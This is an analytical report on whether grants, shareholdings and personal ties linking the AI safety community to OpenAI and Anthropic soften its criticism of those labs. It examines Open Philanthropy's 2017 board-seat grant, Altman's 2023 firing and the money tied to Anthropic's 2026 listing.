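# Do Funding and Staff Ties to Frontier AI Labs Mute the AI Safety Community's Criticism?

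## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. It is small, with on the order of a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Much of its attention goes to the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. The community and the labs share a history. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues to start Anthropic and promised to put safety first, as Reuters recounted in a June 2026 story carried by Inside Retail.

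Critics claim that the AI safety community's ties to frontier AI labs soften its members' criticism of them. They add that members blame "race dynamics" for dangerous decisions rather than the executives who chose to race. The charge combines several claims that need different evidence.

### The people and the money

Many people in the AI safety community, and most of its early money, came from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. AFP, in an October 2026 explainer in The Standard, traced EA's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In 2009 the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What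 We Can, which asks people to give away at least a tenth of their income. EA's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, including AI. The movement shares many members and ideas with rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has argued for about two decades that an AI far smarter than people might kill everyone.

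The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work through Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) said in its renaming announcement that it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion across all causes and had worked on AI safety since 2015. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that by October 2023 the funder had spent more than $330 million to address harms from future AI models. That included $2.7 million for the think tank Rethink Priorities to study AI governance, and Rethink Priorities in turn funded a newer policy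 institute.

In this report, a tie is a grant, shareholding, job, expected donation, friendship or marriage that links a person or body in AI safety to a frontier lab. A grant from Coefficient Giving is only an indirect tie, through people like Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. He also once shared a home with Dario Amodei and married Amodei's sister Daniela, an Anthropic co-founder. One person's posts can also link institutions. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organisation RAND, sat until the end of 2023 on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, according to VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*.

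### One release, two explanations

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that safety staff had nine days to assess the model and worked 20 hours or more a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes granted it before, but this time she told them the date could not move. According to the article, the deadline was "largely dictated by another company: Google", which planned to show new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May.

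That is a structural explanation. It traces dangerous AI development to competition and incentives that would push anyone in the same position.

*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a sixteen-year-old ChatGPT user, describes the same release differently. It alleges that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in the year, that its chief executive Sam Altman learned of Google's date and "moved up the launch", and that he "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time to probe the model for misuse. This is an individual explanation, which traces dangerous development to the choices of named leaders who could have acted otherwise. No court has found these allegations true. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes set its release dates, and that it had followed a deliberate process for GPT-4o.

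The two versions give nearly the same facts and differ mainly in who sets the date. Both include Google's conference and the shortened testing (one week in the complaint, as in the Washington Post report that The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarised). The two can also be combined. The June 2026 filing in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint*, a suit over another user's suicide, says in one sentence that Altman, facing competition and afraid of falling behind, overruled his safety team. Kahn and colleagues switch between the two versions. Later in the same article, they attribute the early release of another model, o1, to Altman's wish to impress investors.

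The explanations differ on whether another chief executive in Altman's position at the time would have done the same. If so, replacing Altman would achieve little, and the remedy is a rule that binds every lab. If not, it makes sense to name him, sue him or remove him.

The launch of ChatGPT is close to a natural experiment for comparing the individual and structural explanations. According to the Reuters story, Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back. Anthropic later said it did so for safety research. OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023. After rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman in mid-November 2022, he told staff to ship as fast as possible, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Two labs with similar technology had chosen differently, which favours the individual explanation. But Anthropic launched Claude a few months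 later and then spent about three years catching up, which is roughly what the structural explanation would predict for the lab that waited.

### Moloch

The community calls the purest form of the structural explanation "Moloch". Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists and effective altruists, took the name from the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. His *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) uses it for competition that drives everyone to an outcome nobody wants. In a passage that Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* reprints, he asked, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" People competing for some good get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing another value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. In the end everyone's relative position is about what it was, and everyone is worse off. The entry on Moloch at the Alignment Forum,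 a discussion site for AI safety researchers, classes this as a bad Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing course alone.

Suppose two labs each choose between full testing and a rushed release. If both test, each gets 3 points. If one rushes while the other tests, the one that rushes gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both rush, each gets 1. Each lab does better by rushing whether its rival tests (4 instead of 3) or rushes (1 instead of 0). So both rush and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

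The result depends on those payoffs, and some of them reflect what the lab's leaders want. If the chief executive cares about the danger or expects to be held liable for it, the payoff of every rushed release might fall by 2. Testing would then be the better choice whether the competitor tests (3 against 2) or rushes (0 against −1), so the trap would disappear even with the competitor still there. An appeal to Moloch therefore does not settle whether a leader was to blame. That depends on how much the lab would have lost by waiting, and it is hard to see how launching GPT-4o a few weeks after Google's conference would have threatened OpenAI's survival.

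Readers can easily skip that step. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* concluded that so much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one", which is the way of thinking that critics of the community fear.

### Four links

The claim that ties mute criticism is a chain, and it can break at any of these points:

1. A tie exists between a person or organisation in AI safety and a frontier lab.
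2. The tie gives them a reason to go easy on that lab.
3. They do in fact withhold or soften criticism because of it.
4. The criticism that remains shifts from leaders to structures.

Muted criticism covers the last two items: it is criticism that people withhold, soften, or move from named people to impersonal causes.

A tie may give a critic no reason to go easy, or even a reason to be harsher. Someone with a stake in Anthropic has, if anything, a motive to be hard on OpenAI. Even when a tie does give a critic a reason to go easy, it may have no effect. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, described Anthropic's links to EA at length and aired the suspicion that money from Anthropic's staff would favour friendly groups. The same article disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder. This one example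 shows that an organisation can write critically about its own ties, but not how often that happens. A muted critic may also say nothing, rather than shift to structural criticism.

Critics can also shift to structural language when no tie explains it. Sarah Myers West directs the AI Now Institute, a New York policy group outside the AI safety community that calls for attention to AI's present harms. In AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, she called the competition among labs "a race to the bottom". Structural language alone is therefore weak evidence about ties.

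### How a tie could reach what people say

The most obvious way ties could mute criticism is through personal gain, since a person who owns shares in a lab loses money if criticism hurts it. The hope of grants could also mute criticism, though less directly. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Karnofsky has written that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Transformer quoted a commenter who predicted that donors from the industry would hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them". A nonprofit that hopes for their money could hesitate for the same reason, even if nobody asks it to.

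Loyalty can mute criticism even when no money is involved. People find it hard to call a former housemate reckless in print, and harder if they will meet at the next conference. Fear of losing access matters most to third-party evaluators such as METR, which test a lab's models and depend on the lab for access to them. Contracts silence people more directly. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise a company, and confidentiality terms can have a similar effect. The current and former OpenAI employees who spoke to Kahn and colleagues all asked for anonymity because they feared breaching nondisclosure clauses. Such contracts need not bias anyone's judgement, but they may stop a person who knows exactly what is wrong from publishing it.

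Selection differs from the other mechanisms because no individual has to soften their criticism or change their mind. The effect comes from who joins, stays or gets funded. If labs hire people who already trust them, and funders prefer applicants who work well with labs, the field becomes less critical of labs even though every member is sincere. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She alleges a motive, but funding choices could produce the same pattern without it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a March 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a structural explanation of this kind for the community's own behaviour, discussing Anthropic and the organisations that are supposed to oversee it.

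### What a conflict of interest does and does not prove

Conflicts of interest have been studied for longer in medicine than in AI. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by an Institute of Medicine committee in 2009, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. For a doctor the primary interest is the patient's welfare, and for a safety researcher it would be an honest account of the danger. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, and favours to friends and colleagues. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, but the committee added that money is not necessarily more corrupting than the other interests.

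On this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone. Saying that Karnofsky has one when he writes about Anthropic describes his situation without judging his honesty. The committee had a practical reason for defining conflicts this way, because outsiders usually cannot establish motives and people can be influenced without knowing it. Even a sincere denial therefore settles little. A documented tie often shows that there is a risk of influence, but it does not show that anyone softened their criticism because of it.

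An author's interests also don't refute an argument. Coefficient Giving explains its AI work structurally: frontier companies collect the rewards of faster progress while the risks fall mostly on others, so competition leads firms to underinvest in safety. This is ordinary economic reasoning that anyone can check, even though the organisation has connections to Anthropic and can give this explanation without naming any executive. West also warns of a race to the bottom, and whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it.

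Interests matter much more when readers have to take a judgement on trust. If an evaluator reports that an unreleased model is safe enough, hardly anyone outside can repeat the tests. The committee made a similar point about patients, who can rarely judge a prescription for themselves.

The committee also distinguished a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties conflict. Some restraint towards the labs may be of the second kind. An evaluator who keeps quiet in public in order to continue testing dangerous models is weighing candour against another way of reducing risk, and may judge that trade-off rightly or wrongly. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Critics see motivated reasoning in this, but it could equally be a strategy he would recommend without any ties to the Amodeis.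 We can't determine which from his words alone.

### What would count as evidence

The claim would gain support if people with ties to a lab were easier on that lab than people without ties who have similar expertise, hold similar views of the risk, and are judging the same event. Without those controls, the comparison may only show that optimists take jobs at AI companies. It would be stronger evidence if the same person became easier on a lab after forming a tie to it, provided that the softening did not begin earlier and lead to the tie. A double standard would be stronger still. For example, a person with Anthropic ties might criticize Altman by name when OpenAI rushes a release, but talk about race dynamics when Anthropic does something similar. A general preference for structural explanations would not explain that difference, since it would apply to both companies.

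The claim would lose support if people with ties to a lab named its executives in their criticism as readily as people without ties do, if their tone stayed the same when they acquired shares or left a job, or if critics with no ties relied on structural explanations just as much. If people are holding back as a strategy, they should be blunter in private than in public, and gentle towards any lab whose cooperation they need, including labs in which they have no stake.

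All of these tests have flaws. One lab may deserve less criticism than another, so the events compared must be similar. Withheld criticism leaves no text to count, and silence can also mean agreement. A before-and-after comparison cannot detect selection, because selection doesn't change what anyone says. Detecting it requires knowing whom the labs and funders turned away, and why.

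## What did Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI buy, and did it quiet the funder?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit just over a year old, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The tie is unusually well documented because Open Philanthropy published its reasons, disclosed the personal relationships involved and listed the questions it would ask when it reviewed the grant. In November 2023 directors from the same network helped fire OpenAI's chief executive.

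### The terms

According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with this proposal.

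Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. The funder reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on risk, so it was worth building a relationship early. It also hoped that a partnership with a leading lab would give work on AI risk more legitimacy and improve career prospects in the field.

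The seat gave Karnofsky influence but not control. He was one of six directors at the end of 2017, according to John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which draws on tax filings. He had to persuade other directors to get his way, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms with all five, including Sam Altman.

Open Philanthropy already thought well of OpenAI's leaders, whom it described as "highly value-aligned with us". It had once disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected that some might arise. Open Philanthropy also stated that OpenAI staff had reviewed this text before publication, which gave the people it was praising a chance to comment on the praise. They may only have checked facts, and nobody has said whether they changed anything.

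### Disclosure without recusal

In a short relationship disclosure, Open Philanthropy said that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also said that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who would join OpenAI in 2018. In the same text, Open Philanthropy counted the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage because they would help the organisations communicate.

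Open Philanthropy did not say whether anyone had stepped aside from the decision because of a personal interest. This omission matters for two reasons. First, Karnofsky said at an event that June that he and Cari Tuna gave final approval to grants, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017). He was describing the usual process, so this doesn't establish that he approved the OpenAI grant. Second, Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisors in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs most worth getting close to, and at least two of its technical advisors worked at OpenAI. It did not name the advisors it had relied on.

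In 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed who lived with whom, but not who made the grant decision. A later appointment came with a recusal statement. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the company, put Christiano on its board while he was also advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

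### Hoffman's argument

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who followed both organisations, thought that what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI was worth much more than $30 million. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) reasoned that the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, at about 3% of the money it could eventually expect, so OpenAI must have received something else. The obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project. He called the exchange "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

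In the comments below the post, Hoffman explained how this could affect what people say by imagining someone who wanted to help with AI safety a year later. That person would see that Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and safety groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, and that none of these groups had spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems. The newcomer would conclude that the field approved of OpenAI. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if several groups with the same funder said nothing. Hoffman was making a prediction, and he offered no evidence that any group was holding back.

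One commenter, who disclosed a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organisations, objected that OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval because it had full funding, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a seat for free, and taken the money so that it could refuse seats to others. Another commenter pointed out that donors had pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI but might not have paid much of it yet.

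Hoffman replied that if the money mattered to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that he believed increased the danger, and if it didn't, OpenAI had mainly gained Open Philanthropy's visible support. He added that OpenAI could have asked Karnofsky for advice without a donation or a board seat.

The $30 million grant was a small part of the pledges to OpenAI but a much larger share of what OpenAI actually spent. A later critic on LessWrong, the rationalists' main discussion site, noted that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. Those expenses therefore came to about $32 million, and the grant's $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of them.

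Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, disputed that it had sped OpenAI up. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI could have drawn on its earlier pledges, and that without the grant it would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019. He gave effectively no weight to the possibility that OpenAI would never have started, and he hoped the funder's involvement had slowed things down. One commenter disagreed, arguing that research is partly luck, so an extra $30 million buys more attempts at a breakthrough, and a breakthrough attracts the next investor. Moskovitz, who had sat on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, answered that labs raise money on a good story and smaller milestones.

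Moskovitz has a reasonable case on acceleration, but it strengthens Hoffman's other point. Moskovitz recalled that Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy join but would not have minded if it declined. If so, OpenAI gave up a board seat for money it could have done without, though goodwill from the largest funder of its likely critics would have been worth having. Moskovitz gave a more ordinary explanation, that young organisations routinely give seats to their major backers, and both could be true. Open Philanthropy had also said that it wanted the partnership to bring legitimacy to AI risk work, so Hoffman was right about at least one half of the exchange.

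### What the funder said in public

At the June 2017 event, an audience member told Karnofsky about worries that OpenAI was contributing directly to bad outcomes. Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing", said that his concerns were not zero and mentioned past disagreements with things OpenAI had done. He also said that OpenAI's founders had "genuinely really good intentions" and were willing to give up profit for them. He explained that Open Philanthropy knew how to influence universities but not companies, and that it could not make a grant to Google Brain. Before deciding on the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy had gone through the arguments with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, two of the groups most concerned about the danger. It funded both, so their advice was not fully independent either.

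Six months later, Karnofsky made a more revealing remark about Open Philanthropy's grants in general, recorded in *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event December 4, 2017* (2018). Asked whether any grants had failed, he openly described one, a programme to match Haitian farm workers with American visas. But he added that Open Philanthropy often kept such assessments in-house, because publishing too much could "endanger our relationship with partners and grantees". At the same event he called OpenAI a major ongoing financial commitment.

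That is close to an admission of muted criticism, because the funder had a reason to criticize its grantees less in public and acted on it. However, the rule applied to every grantee, including campaigners against caging hens and for prison reform, so it would have covered OpenAI even if Karnofsky had never met the Amodeis. He defended the rule as the way to do the most good.

The rule also bears on Open Philanthropy's reviews of the grant, because an honest answer about OpenAI's leaders would have meant judging named people. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organisations' leaders still agreed. It did not promise to publish the answers, and in November 2025 the grant's web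 page still had no review or notice of renewal. The reviews may have appeared elsewhere, or stayed in-house as Karnofsky's remarks would suggest.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but he called the claim that OpenAI was a negative force "highly debatable". He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. Much of the grant's purpose, he said, had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he thought that had brought benefits.

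None of these statements criticises a named OpenAI leader. No comparable statements are known from 2018 to 2022, which covers most of Karnofsky's time on the board, though some may exist in forgotten interviews or posts.

An innocent explanation for the silence in those years is that directors generally have a duty to keep a board's business confidential, even after they leave. Moskovitz wrote that he was unsure what he could share for legal reasons. He said only that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another commenter remembered hearing second-hand that the board seat had led to good changes that a non-disclosure agreement kept secret. A non-disparagement agreement apparently doesn't explain Karnofsky's silence, since he wrote in 2022 that he had not signed one with OpenAI.

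Confidentiality can't explain everything. It protects what a director learns in the role, but he can still discuss public events such as the creation of the for-profit arm. It also didn't obviously bind Open Philanthropy staff who knew nothing of the board's business. But a director who attacks his own chief executive in the press can expect to lose his influence inside the company. By taking the seat, Open Philanthropy gave up much of its freedom to criticise in exchange for a chance to raise concerns privately. That would have been true even if Karnofsky had known nobody at OpenAI. Outsiders can't check how he used that chance.

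### The board removes Altman

Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021. Loeber reports, without quoting him, that he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI issued no press release, and his name disappeared from its website between October and November. His housemate, Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI in late 2020 and went on to found Anthropic, a rival, so Karnofsky seems to have stayed on the board for most of a year after that departure. Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

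Before they left OpenAI, the founders of Anthropic reportedly asked its board to push Altman out, and failed. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes the New York Times story, which was based on three people familiar with the attempt. Karnofsky was a director at the time, and his response is not known. If the story is right, some of the people with the closest ties to OpenAI blamed its chief executive personally and told the board, but the public didn't hear about it for years. People who hold back public criticism as a strategy would behave this way, but so would departing staff who were worried about their contracts.

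Helen Toner joined the board in September 2021. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to take over his seat. A commenter on Loeber's timeline objected that the agreement over the seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have suggested her but not appointed her. If so, Open Philanthropy had no formal power over the board by 2023.

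On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman. The directors who remained were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Toner and McCauley also both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Four directors out of six is a bare majority, so the removal presumably needed both Toner's and McCauley's votes. OpenAI soon rehired Altman, changed its board and later gave him back his seat (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), while Toner and McCauley lost theirs.

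This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim. Two people from the funder's network voted to remove Altman, with serious consequences for themselves. Their vote is also hard to reconcile with a purely structural view, on which replacing him would have achieved little.

The episode is harder to interpret because the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. If he had misled directors about safety, the firing was the kind of criticism the community supposedly avoids, but if the dispute was over ordinary dealings between a chief executive and his board, it tells us much less about how the network responds to dangerous AI development. Fan and Nguyen describe concerns over AI safety as the rationale offered for the removal, but the announcement did not mention such concerns. In either case, the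 directors thought they knew enough to dismiss Altman but did not tell the public what they knew. Legal caution could account for that, as it could for Karnofsky's silence.

Toner had also mildly criticised OpenAI in an academic paper. According to the same commenter on Loeber's timeline, Altman then began saying that she should be fired for it, and a participant in a forum discussion wrote that she had apologised. If these accounts are accurate, sitting on the board made even mild public criticism risky for her, though she still voted against Altman.

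By 2023 the network's closest family tie was to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Loeber, writing the day after Altman was fired, saw "a hint of corporate conflict" in Open Philanthropy's link to Anthropic. He accused nobody of acting on it, and nothing suggests that Toner or McCauley did. Still, the firing shows that the 2017 partnership did not protect Altman, but not whether the same people would have acted against a lab that their friends still ran.

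### Who answers for the grant

Some in the community have complained that nobody accounted for the decision. A LessWrong question titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* asked how the funder had used its influence, and the site still marked it "No answers". The complaint is only partly fair, since Moskovitz replied to the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote a good deal about whether the money sped up OpenAI but very little about what the seat achieved.

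About seven years after the grant, a LessWrong post argued that OpenAI was predictably putting progress ahead of safety, and that everyone involved in recommending the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, should have no further part in AI safety decisions. The post argued that the board seat had achieved little, since the board removed Altman but could not keep him from returning, and that the grant had helped OpenAI look safe and encouraged people to take jobs there.

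Defenders replied that the grant was meant to influence OpenAI, not to speed it up, and that a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. When the board fired Altman, prediction markets implied a substantial chance that he would not return. If he hadn't, critics would be unlikely to call the grant's effect on governance small. This is a good answer to the charge that the failure was obvious in 2017, but it doesn't show that the influence was worth its price. Most of the information needed to show that is confidential.

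The thread then turned into an argument about blame. One participant called the post scapegoating and recommended the "blameless postmortem", a software engineering practice in which investigators look for the causes of a failure without accusing anyone, so that the people involved will speak freely. Another replied that this suits a manager investigating his own staff, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. The first participant conceded that this changed things, and said they would have had more sympathy with a demand for an investigation or an apology. Here the preference for looking for causes rather than blaming people protected the community's own leaders. But the argument for it was a general one about how organisations learn, and people with no link to either lab also make it about hospitals and airlines.

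A participant who since 2018 had opposed the strategy of working inside the labs offered to defend much of the post in public. This person predicted that an opponent would be hard to find, because most people who disagreed were bound by confidentiality or did not want to imply anything bad about Anthropic. But someone who largely disagreed promptly offered to debate.

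## How much of the community's money depends on Anthropic?

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money and got a board seat. The community's financial ties to Anthropic are larger. Three of effective altruism's biggest funders bought shares in Anthropic early on. Anthropic's founders and staff have since promised to give away much of their wealth, and some of that is likely to reach AI safety groups. Most of this wealth existed only on paper until Anthropic went public in November 2026.

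### The early investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The first investors paid 26 cents a share, adjusted for a later split, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock market site. At the 2026 listing price of $83, each dollar they invested was worth about $319. A June 2026 article, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, named Tallinn among the early backers who stood to gain from a listing. He apparently still held shares then, though the size of his stake is unclear.

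The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors, invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 through his companies FTX and Alameda Research. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and the reported sale price at $884 million, though that price may cover only part of the stake. If the estate received the early-2024 price of $3 a share, the shares it sold for $884 million would have been worth about $24 billion at the listing. The proceeds belonged to the estate, so this stake no longer gives anyone in AI safety a reason to protect Anthropic. But FTX's collapse showed the community the risk of depending on one donor. According to Transformer, nonprofits had counted on grants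 from FTX's charitable fund, and some later faced demands to return the money.

Moskovitz's stake matters more today, because his fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes valued the holding at $500 million in November 2025 and later said it could be as much as 0.8% of the company. The Protos article covers a post by the Substack author Kevin Bass, who accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares. Protos said it had not checked the accusation.

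Those two figures imply holdings of different sizes. At $14.10 a share, the price investors paid in late summer 2025, $500 million would have been about 35 million shares, or 0.27% of those outstanding after the listing. At $83 a share, those shares would be worth about $2.9 billion, whereas a 0.8% stake would be worth about $8.8 billion. The nonprofit's holding was therefore probably worth between $3 billion and $9 billion at the listing, if it had sold nothing.

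Moskovitz has said, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Both statements can be true, because Coefficient Giving directs money that other bodies hold. "Our foundation" seems to mean Good Ventures. The latest available tax filing for Good Ventures reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't mention Anthropic, but it groups private investments into generic categories, so Good Ventures could still hold the shares.

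If the transfer is complete, Moskovitz is right that he can't spend the money on himself, which is a good answer to a charge of profiteering. But he still has a conflict of interest, because a higher share price lets his philanthropy do more of what he thinks is important. For a billionaire who believes his grants save lives, that could well be a stronger motive than getting richer.

Foundations outside effective altruism hold Anthropic shares too. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network announced that their organizations had bought some with the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Ford also supports the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from AI systems already in use. If a funder's shares were enough to soften its grantees' criticism, groups like the League should have softened theirs too.

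### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), an NPR story on WGCU, the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its founders sold more than 23 million. With a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the total came to more than $107 billion, a record. Dario Amodei received about $280 million from his sales.

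Press reports valued Anthropic at from just over $1 trillion to $2 trillion because they used different share prices and share counts. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) used the opening price of $111.50. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) valued the company at the first day's close at $1.3 trillion on the shares outstanding and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted". A fully diluted count adds shares that the company may still have to issue, for example to staff with stock options. The table applies both counts to four prices, with the diluted count inferred from the reported valuations.

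| Share price | Value on about 13.2 billion outstanding shares | Value on about 18.2 billion diluted shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| $73.00 (low by 27 November) | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The last price comes from onvista's *Anthropic* (2026). That low, eight days after the listing, was about 12% below the offer price.

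Some employees had sold shares before the listing. In May 2025 the company offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by people who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A second offer in February 2026 let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in total.

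Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the prospectus's many dates for releasing shares from the lock-up. The largest release, of about 3 billion shares, follows the results for the first quarter of 2027 and comes no later than 17 May. The founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

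Many employees can't give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027 either. Until then, the staff and the charities they have in mind are exposed to the share price and can do little to reduce that risk. If concern for the price mutes criticism of Anthropic, the effect should be strongest in these months.

### Which promises are binding?

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth is the largest promise and the least secure. Dagens PS' Swedish article *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the pledge is voluntary and revocable. Its value also depends on the share price. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. Transformer valued it at $37.8 billion in March. The Associated Press, which describes the pledge as 80% of the founders' equity, valued it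 at $112 billion at the offer price. At $73 a share, it would be worth about $98 billion.

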